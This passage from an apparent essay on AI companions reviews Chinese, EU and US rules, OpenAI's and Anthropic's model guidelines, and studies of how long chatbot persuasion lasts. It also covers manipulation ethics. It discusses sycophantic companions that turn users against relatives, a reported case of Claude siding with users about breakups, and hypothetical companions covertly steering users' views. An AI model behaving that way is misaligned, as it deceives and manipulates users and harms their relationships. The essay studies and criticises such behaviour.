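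These effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check whether anyone went on to have the conversation. Still, the effects show how attitudes and time could affect each other. If the daughter expects her brother to need a long explanation, and feels she has already talked the quarrel through with her companion, she has two reasons not to call him. She may then not find out that he understands her well.

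People can expect a conversation to be hard work and still trust the other person and feel empathy for them. The deactivation experiment and the Character.AI surveys measured outcomes such as loneliness, support and contact, but not trust or empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation about a conflict, but this is little evidence about the effects of a year of conversations. There is not yet good evidence on whether long use of a companion changes how much people trust their families or how well they can see their families' point of view.

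In the experiment with students, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return the care when they were texting a person. A companion has no troubles for its user to ask about unless its developer has scripted them. Someone who replaces many human conversations with a companion may therefore get less practice at looking after other people. Researchers could test this by asking relatives whether the user has become a better or worse listener.

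Displacement itself also affects relatives. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when a person turns to a chatbot instead of a parent or friend, that parent or friend loses company and support too. A daughter may feel as warmly toward her mother as ever but call less often, and her mother will notice.

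## Rules on AI that affects human relationships

A law that protected people's relationships from AI companions would have to address both companions that take up time users could spend with other people and companions that make users think less of the people in their lives. China has come closest to writing such a law. European and American laws cover parts of the problem but don't protect relationships as such. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for their own models.

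### What China bans

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full text into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes it in English.

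The Measures apply to services that offer the public in mainland China ongoing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. The text doesn't mention foreign providers, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably don't cover them.

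Three of the bans bear directly on users' relationships and on manipulation. Providers must not

- cater to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships (Article 8),
- use psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests (also Article 8), or
- make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence (Article 10).

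The first ban comes close to describing what sycophantic chatbots did in experiments, but sources differ on whether its parts are joined by "and" or "or." Latham & Watkins uses "and," which would require regulators to find flattery, dependence and damage to relationships together. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), which appears in English on a Chinese government website, uses "or." Under that wording, a companion that flatters its users too much would break the rule even if their relationships were fine. City-Yuwa's translation is closer to "and," since it describes catering that induces dependence and damages relationships.

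The text also doesn't define damage, so a regulator could count a slight drop in satisfaction with other people, like the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, or count only a breakup or an estrangement.

The ban on manipulation protects the user's interests. If a companion talks a woman out of calling her mother, the mother loses something too, but the ban doesn't cover her loss. Other parts of Article 8 protect third parties by forbidding content that insults or defames people, promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, or stirs up antagonism between groups. A companion that fed its user's dislike of an ethnic minority could therefore break the rules even if it didn't make the user dependent on it.

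The ban in Article 10 concerns a provider's goals, which are hard to prove. Few companies would write down that they want to replace their users' friends. If a company trained its companion to keep people talking, the companion might still replace those friends, and the company could truthfully deny that this was its goal.

Some of the other requirements are easier to check. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave when they ask, without prolonging the conversation.

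### Which services count, and what a violation costs

The December 2025 draft was broader. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that it covered AI that imitates human traits and engages in "emotional interaction," which could describe nearly any public chatbot. The final version requires the interaction to be ongoing and adds the list of exemptions. It also drops a rule that would have stopped companions from imitating an elderly user's relatives. Providers now only have to give elderly users guidance and warnings, so companies could apparently still sell them companions that imitate their relatives.

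It remains unclear how the rules apply when someone uses a general assistant as a companion. The same program might write a user's reports and console her about her mother. During drafting, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a test that Singer and Sheehan describe. An exchange would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, what it recognizes affects its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style." Many assistants would probably meet at least two of these when a user is upset. But the final rule also requires the emotional interaction to be ongoing, so consoling a user on one evening may not be enough.

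Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), also criticize the final text for its unclear definitions. Even the Economic Information Daily article gives customer service as an example of the services covered, although the Measures exempt most of it. Dong and Wang would separate the duties of companies that provide a service directly from those of companies that provide it indirectly, and they want users' mental condition considered when deciding who needs extra protection. The Measures give special protections to minors and the elderly, but a 35-year-old who has just lost a spouse may be more vulnerable than either.

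Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order the company to fix the problem and make it stop registering new users. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum is 200,000 yuan, for violations that harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, which would lose far more from a shutdown. App stores must also refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

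Chen Liang, who heads a school of AI law in China, told Economic Information Daily that the Measures will encourage companies to stop pursuing excessive engagement. That seems plausible if regulators are willing to suspend popular apps for damaging relationships, though such damage is much harder to document than a missing pop-up.

### Official values

The article that bans manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values," the Communist Party's list of approved civic values, or promotes "historical nihilism," the party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. Article 11 requires training data to conform to socialist core values.

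The Measures bar companies from exploiting a user's loneliness to keep her online, but require them to make sure her companion stays within the state's limits when she talks about politics or history. The ban on stirring up antagonism between groups could stop a companion from turning its user against a minority, but it could also make companies wary of letting the companion discuss that minority's complaints against the government.

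A companion that consistently avoids a subject, or always describes it in the same way, can influence what its user thinks of the people involved, even if none of its sentences are manipulative. Users may not be able to tell that this is happening.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University takes a more favorable view in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide what relationship they want with it, except in extreme situations such as suicide. Xin writes that China accepts that users are vulnerable, considers their relationships with other people, and builds values into the design of AI.

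Xin is right that a law that covers only emergencies won't address a slow change in how someone feels about their family. But a government can protect users' relationships without deciding which political values AI companions must respect. The Measures' ban on damaging relationships would work just as well without the clause on socialist values.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. A system breaks it only if it meets all of these conditions:

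1. It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behavior of a person or group.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

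The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, explain how it interprets these conditions. On the first condition, the Commission accepts that a system can be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, because a model can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. That matters for sycophancy, which models can learn from users' ratings. On the last condition, the Commission counts psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm, and considers how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the affected people are. Open persuasion that respects people's autonomy is allowed.

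Suppose a company secretly instructs its companion to make users feel warmer toward immigrants. The companion never mentions this goal, and it tells touching stories about immigrants who don't exist.

The first condition is probably met, because the stories are false and the companion uses them to influence people. The second is more doubtful, because the Act is about behavior and the experiments mostly changed feelings. However, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that chatbots can affect people's decisions about whether to talk to a real political opponent.

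The third condition could be met if a user relied on an invented story when deciding, for instance, how to vote in a local referendum on housing refugees. But the fourth very likely wouldn't be met, because liking immigrants more doesn't normally harm anyone. The guidelines discuss a similar case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

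If the company reversed the instructions and kept the method, the result could change. A companion that secretly turned its users against immigrants could lead some of them to refuse an immigrant a job or an apartment, and the Act counts harm to other people. Article 5(1)(a) therefore allows or forbids the same deception depending on its likely consequences. Someone who objects to having their feelings changed in secret, whatever the direction, gets no help from it. (Whether they would be right to object is a question for philosophical accounts of manipulation.)

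The rules would be even harder to apply to the daughter's companion, because it agreed with her openly and a few missed phone calls are not obviously significant harm. The case would be stronger if the companion had persuaded her to cut off her whole family, but somebody would have to show that it had impaired her judgment and that she would not have cut them off anyway.

When the ban does apply, the penalties are far heavier than China's. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

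### American laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. Both mainly require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people that they are talking to an AI. New York requires companies to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break.

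Neither law restricts what a companion may tell users about their friends and relatives. A chatbot could repeatedly tell a user that their mother is toxic and still comply with both laws, provided it kept identifying itself as an AI.

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while California lets people sue if a violation has injured them. Singer and Sheehan contrast California's reliance on lawsuits with China's reliance on regulators, and note that nobody has tested either approach at scale. Lawsuits let families raise harms that the legislature didn't list, as some have done by suing under ordinary negligence law. But a person who has grown distant from their family may not consider this an injury, and may not blame the companion for it.

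The federal government has addressed a different kind of influence, ideological bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

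The order applies only to what the government buys, so it wouldn't stop anyone from offering the public a chatbot like the one Crabtree and colleagues used to promote transgender rights. A developer could also sell such a chatbot to an agency more easily by stating its purpose openly. That exception is sensible because it allows persuasion that people can recognize. But the order isn't neutral about what counts as ideology. Its examples include "transgenderism," unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it gives no comparable examples from the political right. American developers who don't want federal contracts can ignore the order, which makes it different from China's rules.

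### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to enter any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions." The word "desire" makes this rule unusually broad. It covers a woman who spends so many evenings with an AI companion that she has no time to visit her mother, and also one who has the time but no longer wants to visit.

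The examples are about quarrels and loneliness. In one, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand. The model should acknowledge the frustration and suggest telling the friends about it or talking to someone else the user trusts. It should not reply that people let you down and that the user can focus on what they have with the AI. In another, a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, and the model should help her think about what changed instead of telling her yes. Anthropic's Claude did nearly the opposite in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed.

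According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added this section, "Respect real-world ties," in October 2025, a month after "No other objectives." The earlier section forbids models to pursue goals of their own, such as earning revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the earlier section as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." But the company decides which time is beneficial, and a user who spends three hours complaining about her mother might rate all of it highly.

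Both sections are at the "root" level, so developers who build on OpenAI's models can't override them. A company that sells a companion app based on GPT therefore shouldn't be able to make the app isolate users. But developers can override the default of presenting political questions objectively. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

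The spec also forbids the assistant from steering users toward "an agenda of its own." But the secretly pro-immigrant companion's agenda would belong to the developer. OpenAI could still object that the app was manipulative or broke its separate usage policies, which forbid some forms of deception. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised not to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

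OpenAI has since added stricter rules for teenagers. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists encouraging offline relationships among the company's main commitments to them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026 to clarify how models should relate to teenagers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the model should no longer call itself a teenager's friend or suggest that it has feelings.

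### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

The pro-immigrant companion would fail this test, since its instructions depend on users not knowing about them. It would fail just as clearly if it made people more hostile. So the constitution's test concerns the method, while the fourth condition of the European ban concerns the outcome. The test could also apply to Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot. Some people might not mind learning that it had a profile of their values, but others would feel manipulated.

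The test is less useful against sycophancy, because a companion that agrees with its user has nothing to hide. The constitution separately tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it against their real interests, and to help those who come to it for emotional support find other support in their lives.

These are the company's intentions, and models don't always follow them, as Anthropic's findings on sycophancy in relationship advice show. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target and acknowledges that its models don't fully follow it. A company can also rewrite its rules at any time, and a harmed user can't fine it for breaking them.

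### What nobody has to measure

None of these rules requires a company to find out whether its AI changes how users feel about other people.

The Chinese Measures come closest to requiring providers to check how their services affect users' relationships. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must report on training data, emergencies, protections for minors and the elderly, complaints, and how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. The list also includes "other" important matters, so a regulator could ask for more. But a provider could report on every named item without asking users how they get along with their families, even though Article 8 forbids providers from damaging those relationships.

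Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The European ban applies only if harm has happened or is likely, but it doesn't require companies to track users over time to look for that harm. OpenAI has published tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. These tests grade the model's responses to sample situations, so they can show that it gave good advice about a quarrel but not whether the people involved reconciled.

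Regulators may be most likely to learn of a damaged relationship through a complaint. China requires providers to accept complaints from the public as well as from users, so in principle the mother could file one herself, but she would first have to know that her daughter had been talking to a companion about her.

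## How long the changes last and what the measurements capture

Finding out whether a companion has damaged its users' relationships would require following those users for months, which researchers have rarely done. The table compares nine of the cases so far. "Points" are points on the feeling thermometer, and asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Case | Length of contact | Comparison group | First effect | Follow-up | What remained |
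|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican chatbot | 5 minutes | Chat about cats and dogs | 9.75 points warmer | 1 week | 1.03 points* |
| Chatbot opponent who agreed | Up to 4 exchanges | Chatbot ally who agreed | Gap between parties 5.29 points smaller | 4 weeks or more | 1.23 points* |
| Chatbot for transgender rights | About 6 exchanges | No conversation | 3.94 points warmer | 1 week | 1.71 points* |
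| Chatbot on immigration | One chat | Chat about smartphones | Less prejudice (d = 0.12) | 5 weeks | Some of it |
| Canvassers in Miami | About 10 minutes | Visit about recycling | About 10 points warmer | 3 months | Still more accepting |
| Video call with an opponent | About 10 minutes | Same call, partner's party unknown | 9 points warmer | 3 months | Nothing (d = −0.02) |
| *Queer Eye* | 3 episodes | No episodes | Less prejudice (d of about 0.5) | None | Unknown |
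| Chatbot that took the user's side in a quarrel | 8 rounds | Chatbot that disapproved | 0.49 less willing to make amends (7-point scale) | None | Unknown |
| Giving up AI | 14 days | 1 day | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower | 2 weeks | 0.16 lower |

Talking to a person instead of a chatbot doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. The canvassers' visits still made a difference after three months, while the video calls, which were about as long, did not. No case in the table involves months with a companion. Only the quarrel involves somebody the user knew, and it has no follow-up.

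### A smaller effect or a smaller sample

When an effect is "no longer significant" at follow-up, it may have shrunk, or the follow-up may have included too few people to detect it. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two possibilities.

The warmth people gained from the Republican chatbot clearly shrank. After a week, even the top of the confidence interval, 2.47 points, was about a quarter of the original 9.75. Lira Luttges and colleagues had expected this, since people build up their attitudes over years and the media presumably reinforce them every day. In the experiment on transgender rights, the estimate of the effect on attitudes had become too imprecise to show whether it shrank.

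*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) studied whether Americans could be persuaded that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Some of the 632 participants discussed the idea with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for it, and the rest wrote a paragraph about their own view. The difference in attitudes between the two groups was d = 0.42 right afterward, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen. The last two differences were not statistically significant.

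By the eighteenth week, only about 350 people were still answering, and about 85 of them had been in the writing group. With so few people, the margin of error is roughly 0.24 in either direction, so the true effect could have been anywhere from zero to most of the original 0.42.

People who had talked to the chatbot were still more favorable than at the start (4.27 against 3.95 on a nine-point scale), while the writing group had not changed significantly. Sheen concludes from this that the change lasted. But a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and the difference between them was not significant when compared directly (p = 0.15).

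Sheen also reports that, of four kinds of argument, only stories still worked after seven weeks. The change since the start was statistically significant only for stories (d = 0.22), but it was practically the same for arguments about the overall good (d = 0.19) and emotional appeals (d = 0.18).

### Older evidence on prejudice

Short follow-ups are an old problem in this field. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. About three-quarters tested what they call light-touch interventions, which are brief, cheap and easy to carry out, such as asking someone to imagine a pleasant meeting with a member of an outgroup. A five-minute chat with a bot would also fit. Of the 319 light-touch studies, 8% measured any outcome a day or more later, and 1% (about three studies) did so after a month.

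The average effect across all 418 experiments was d = 0.36, but it was much larger in small experiments. Those that gave the intervention to 25 people or fewer averaged 0.61, compared with 0.19 for those that gave it to 78 or more. This again suggests publication bias. For instance, a well-known study of imagined contact found an effect of 0.86, but a group of laboratories that repeated it found an effect of 0.10.

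Most of the chatbot experiments are large and preregistered, so they are less prone to this problem than the older studies. The study of GroupEnvoy is an exception, with only 17 Japanese students. The review also left out prejudice against political groups, so its averages don't apply directly to Democrats and Republicans.

Paluck and colleagues cite Lai and colleagues (2016) as rare evidence of what happens after a brief intervention. In that study, the effects on implicit racial preferences, the automatic associations that psychologists measure with timed tests, faded within days, and sometimes within hours. The effects on ratings of warmth may differ, however, because in 34 experiments that measured both implicit and stated attitudes, the effects on one were unrelated to the effects on the other (a correlation of 0.02).

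The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can We Really Reduce Ethnic Prejudice Outside the Lab?*, in which Lemmer and Wagner pooled evaluations of programs that brought ethnic groups into contact in schools and other everyday settings, through activities such as structured discussions or joint learning projects. Participants' ethnic attitudes were better than those of control groups by 0.28 standard deviations soon after the program and by 0.23 between one month and a year later (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34).

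The small difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the effect faded, because the first comes from 79 comparisons and the second from only eight of them. Only 19 of the 79 comparisons assigned people to the program at random, and none measured behavior. Contact by computer had the weakest results, with an effect of 0.08 that was not significant, also based on only eight comparisons.

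A school program might have a more lasting effect than a chat with a Republican bot because students keep seeing the classmates from another ethnic group they worked with, and may have become friends with some of them. A Democrat who closes the chat window goes back to the same news and the same Democratic friends. However, the length of the program made no detectable difference in Lemmer and Wagner's data, and the same was true of media contact.

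### Changes that lasted

Some effects of talking to an AI have lasted much longer than a week. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

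Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that people's moral judgments kept shifting after the conversation ended. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one act, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

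For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's judgment without revealing this. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, argued for severity if the rating was below 5, and chose between the two at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The table shows the average ratings.

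| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the judgment more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The judgments had not moved back after two weeks, but the evidence that they moved further is weak. The additional shifts were 0.23 and 0.17 points, and neither was statistically significant. Ratings after the neutral chats also fell by 0.17 points over the same two weeks.

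Part of the original change may not have come from the chatbot either. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, such as a passing mood or a misreading, so the person's next rating will tend to be lower. Unusually low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued against the first rating, so regression would have moved ratings in the same direction as its arguments. This effect is hard to see in the neutral chats because their averages mix high ratings with low ones, and the two movements cancel out.

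Regression to the mean could also make an effect seem to grow, because participants probably remembered their first rating five minutes later and stayed fairly close to it, but many would have forgotten it after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this out. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act would have been more convincing.

A change of belief might outlast a change in warmth. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory because the evidence for it was discredited can remember that the next day. Warmth toward Republicans is more like a running average of everything a Democrat hears about them, so one pleasant chat soon counts for little.

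One result in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* fits this explanation. After a month, the only effect that was still significant was on people's beliefs about how far their own party's position was from theirs. The effect on how close they thought the other party was to them was no longer significant. Perhaps people keep seeing news about how far away their opponents are, and see less about disagreements among their allies.

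Sheen's second experiment casts doubt on the idea that people hold on to the reasons. Participants who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but accurately remembering the chatbot's argument made no difference. Warmth can also last, as it did in Miami, where canvassers asked people to think about their own experiences. The conversations with lasting effects may be alike in that people talked about something of their own, either the evidence that had convinced them or a time when others judged them. This is a guess from a handful of studies, but it would be easy to test, and companions have many such conversations.

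### What a rating can pick up besides warmth

Some of the apparent fading may be a measurement artifact. If demand effects raise the ratings right after a chat, those ratings will fall later even if nobody's feelings have changed. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting change.

The risk that participants adjust their answers to fit what researchers expect depends on how easily they can guess what a study is about. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, only one group had a conversation, so people in it could easily guess the purpose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, all four groups discussed politics with a partisan chatbot. To bias the comparison, participants would have had to guess that the researchers expected one kind of chatbot to reduce polarization more than another, and adjust their answers to match. Kim and colleagues also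 cite evidence that telling people the purpose of an experiment, or even paying them to give the expected answers, doesn't reliably change the results.

So demand effects probably don't explain all of the changes. The best protection against them is still a survey that seems unrelated to the conversation, like the one in Miami.

People may also rate the bot when the researchers mean to ask about the group. Someone who has just chatted with a courteous Republican chatbot may have it in mind when answering a question about Republicans on the next screen. In programs that bring people together, warmth seems to spread beyond the people involved. Lemmer and Wagner found an effect of 0.26 on attitudes toward the people in the program and 0.32 on attitudes toward their whole group. It is less clear that warmth toward a chatbot spreads to the group it represents. In Wu's experiment, students liked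 the "Chinese" chatbot better than the other one but did not become significantly warmer toward Chinese students.

Hruschka and Appel (2026) dealt with part of this problem by asking how participants felt about humans who disagree with them. Researchers could also ask about the bot and the group separately, then ask again a week later, when the bot is no longer fresh in people's minds.

If equal numbers of similar people drop out of each group, a study becomes less precise but the comparison between groups stays fair. That seems to be roughly what happened in the follow-ups by Lira Luttges and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, where more than 80% of participants returned. If more people drop out of one group than the other, the comparison may be biased, as in the experiment on transgender rights.

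Excluding participants can create the same imbalance. For the experiment that included *Space Invaders*, Lira Luttges and colleagues recruited 753 Democrats and excluded some for reasons set in advance, such as switching browser tabs more than twice during the task. That left 198 people in the group with the Republican chatbot, 244 in the group that chatted about cats and dogs, and 237 in the group that played the game. If the three groups started out equal, the researchers excluded about 21% of the first group but only 3% and 6% of the others. Democrats who kept switching tabs while talking with the Republican chatbot may have been the ones who liked it least. Excluding them can hardly explain an effect of 12 points, but it could have enlarged the effect a little.

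Scores bunched at zero are another difficulty. Suppose a Democrat would answer −20 if the scale allowed it, and a chat improves this to −10. The answer is zero both times, so the change doesn't show. In the cats-and-dogs group, the average rating was 17.0 and the standard deviation was 19.8. On a scale that stops at zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a lot of people are bunched at the bottom. Percentile ranks don't solve this, because everyone who answered zero gets the same rank. A question with more room at the bottom would help, such as whether people would accept a Republican as a neighbor or a relative.

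Finally, some studies, like the one on transgender rights, measure what people say they would do rather than what they do. Only 7% of the outcomes in Paluck and colleagues' review were behavioral. When researchers measure behavior, the results are often weaker. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, people who chatted with an AI came to see their opponents as more morally similar to themselves, but they did not send more money to people who disagreed with them.

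Behavior can also change when attitudes don't. Paluck and colleagues describe an experiment by Mousa in Iraq that added Muslim players to some teams in a Christian soccer league. The Christians on mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims months later, although their stated attitudes had not improved. Measuring only warmth would have made this look like a failure. Similarly, a daughter might start calling her mother again long before she feels any warmer toward her.

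### How many people a study needs

A study that finds no lasting effect is informative only if it had enough people to find one. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With two groups of equal size, the number of people in each has to be about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% cutoff, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. Because the effect size is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

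| Effect of the Republican chatbot | d | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 0.46 | 74 |
| After a week, two studies combined | 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| After a week, newer study alone | 0.05 | about 6,270 |

A study easily large enough to detect the immediate effect can thus be far too small to detect what is left of it. The newer study had about 460 people in each group after a week.

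Measuring warmth before the chat as well as after makes a study more precise, because researchers can subtract much of the difference between naturally warm and naturally cold people. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of r, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. In the newer study, this adjustment cut the margin of error after a week from about 2.7 thermometer points to 1.4. The study could then reliably detect an effect of about 2 points, or a d of 0.10, which is still twice the size of the effect it found.

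### A six-month trial

A study that follows people after a single chat can't show how a companion affects them over months, because users talk to their companions day after day. An effect that fades within a week may still build up if daily chats renew it.

If a fifth of a chat's effect survives for a week and the effect fades at a steady rate, about 79% survives from one day to the next. If every daily chat then added as much as the first, the total would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.79), or nearly five times the effect of one chat. For the Republican chatbot, that would be more than 45 points of warmth, which is implausible. Later chats presumably add less, because the user has heard most of it before, but how much less is unknown. Lira Luttges and colleagues leave open whether repeated contact could build lasting warmth, and Kim and colleagues expect that lasting change may require repeated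 contact.

A trial that could settle the matter for companions would randomly assign adults who don't yet use one to four groups for six months:

- One group would get an ordinary companion, as companies sell it.
- Another would get the same companion with instructions to acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid verdicts on people it has heard about only from the user, and suggest asking those people for their side.
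- A third would write in a journaling app about as often as the others chat.
- The last would get no new app.

The journaling group would show whether any harm comes from the companion or just from brooding every evening. The group with no app would show whether even a well-behaved companion reduces the time users spend with other people.

Before the trial, participants would name five people they know, including a close relative and someone they had recently quarreled with. The main outcome, fixed in advance, would be how warmly participants felt toward these five people after six months. Participants would also answer questions about trust, and about groups such as immigrants and supporters of the other party. A separate survey team would ask all these questions, mixed in with many others, after one, three and six months, so that participants would be less likely to connect them with the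 app. Another survey three months after the trial ended would show which changes lasted once people no longer had to use the companion.

Ratings would not be enough, so the researchers could also count calls and messages to the five people, with everyone's permission, and ask those people whether the participant had become easier or harder to talk to. They could test cognitive empathy directly by asking the daughter to guess how her mother would answer a few questions about their quarrel, then comparing her guesses with her mother's own answers.

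By the formula, a study needs 1,568 people in each group to detect an effect of d = 0.10. If warmth at the start correlates at 0.7 with warmth six months later, about 800 are enough. If 30% drop out, researchers would have to recruit about 1,140 for each group, or nearly 4,600 in total. That is expensive but feasible, since the French experiment had more than 12,000 participants. Researchers should pay people for answering the surveys whether or not they keep using the app, and analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to. Otherwise, the results would leave out people who got bored with the companion or disliked it.

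Many people in the trial's comparison groups would still use ChatGPT or something similar, which would make the differences between groups smaller. The companies would have to keep the same model running for six months. Because the trial could do harm, the researchers should not make any companion more flattering than the ones already on sale, and they would need a way to help participants who turned out to be in danger from a partner or relative.

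The four groups would make the results fairly easy to interpret. If users of the ordinary companion came to feel less warmly toward the people they had quarreled with, and the journaling group didn't, then writing about the quarrel every evening could not be the cause. If users of the more careful companion didn't either, the likely cause would be the ordinary companion's manner, which companies could change.

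## When changing someone's feelings about others is manipulation

A trial could show whether a more careful companion leaves people warmer toward their families, but not whether it is acceptable for a company to try to make them warmer, or whether it must tell them that it is doing so. Suppose a company decides that its users would be better off with more empathy. Over several months, its companion asks the daughter about her mother's side of the quarrel, mentions her mother's good qualities, and raises the subject on evenings when she seems in a forgiving mood. It never tells her that it is doing this on purpose. Eventually she calls her mother, and she is glad she did.

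Many people would be pleased for her and still feel that the company had done something wrong. Whether it manipulated her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers agree more about what it isn't. They usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. But a definition needs more than these two distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, points out that dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion nor coercion, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

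### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

Their best argument is that people are constantly influenced but don't constantly feel manipulated, because they can usually recognize an influence and allow for it. A customer who knows that a salesperson earns a commission can discount the praise. Hidden influence takes away that chance, which is why people who discover it later feel "played." This fits the empathy companion well. The daughter doesn't know that the company has a plan, so she can't consider whether she agrees with it.

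However, some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. She may have understood what he was doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is trying to hide the strategy and failing, but Janice's father doesn't seem to be trying to hide anything.

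Klenk also objects that under this definition, influence stops counting as manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it, so whether manipulation happened would depend on how alert the victim was. The definition might also lead governments to teach people to spot manipulation when they ought to restrain the companies responsible.

### Leading people into error

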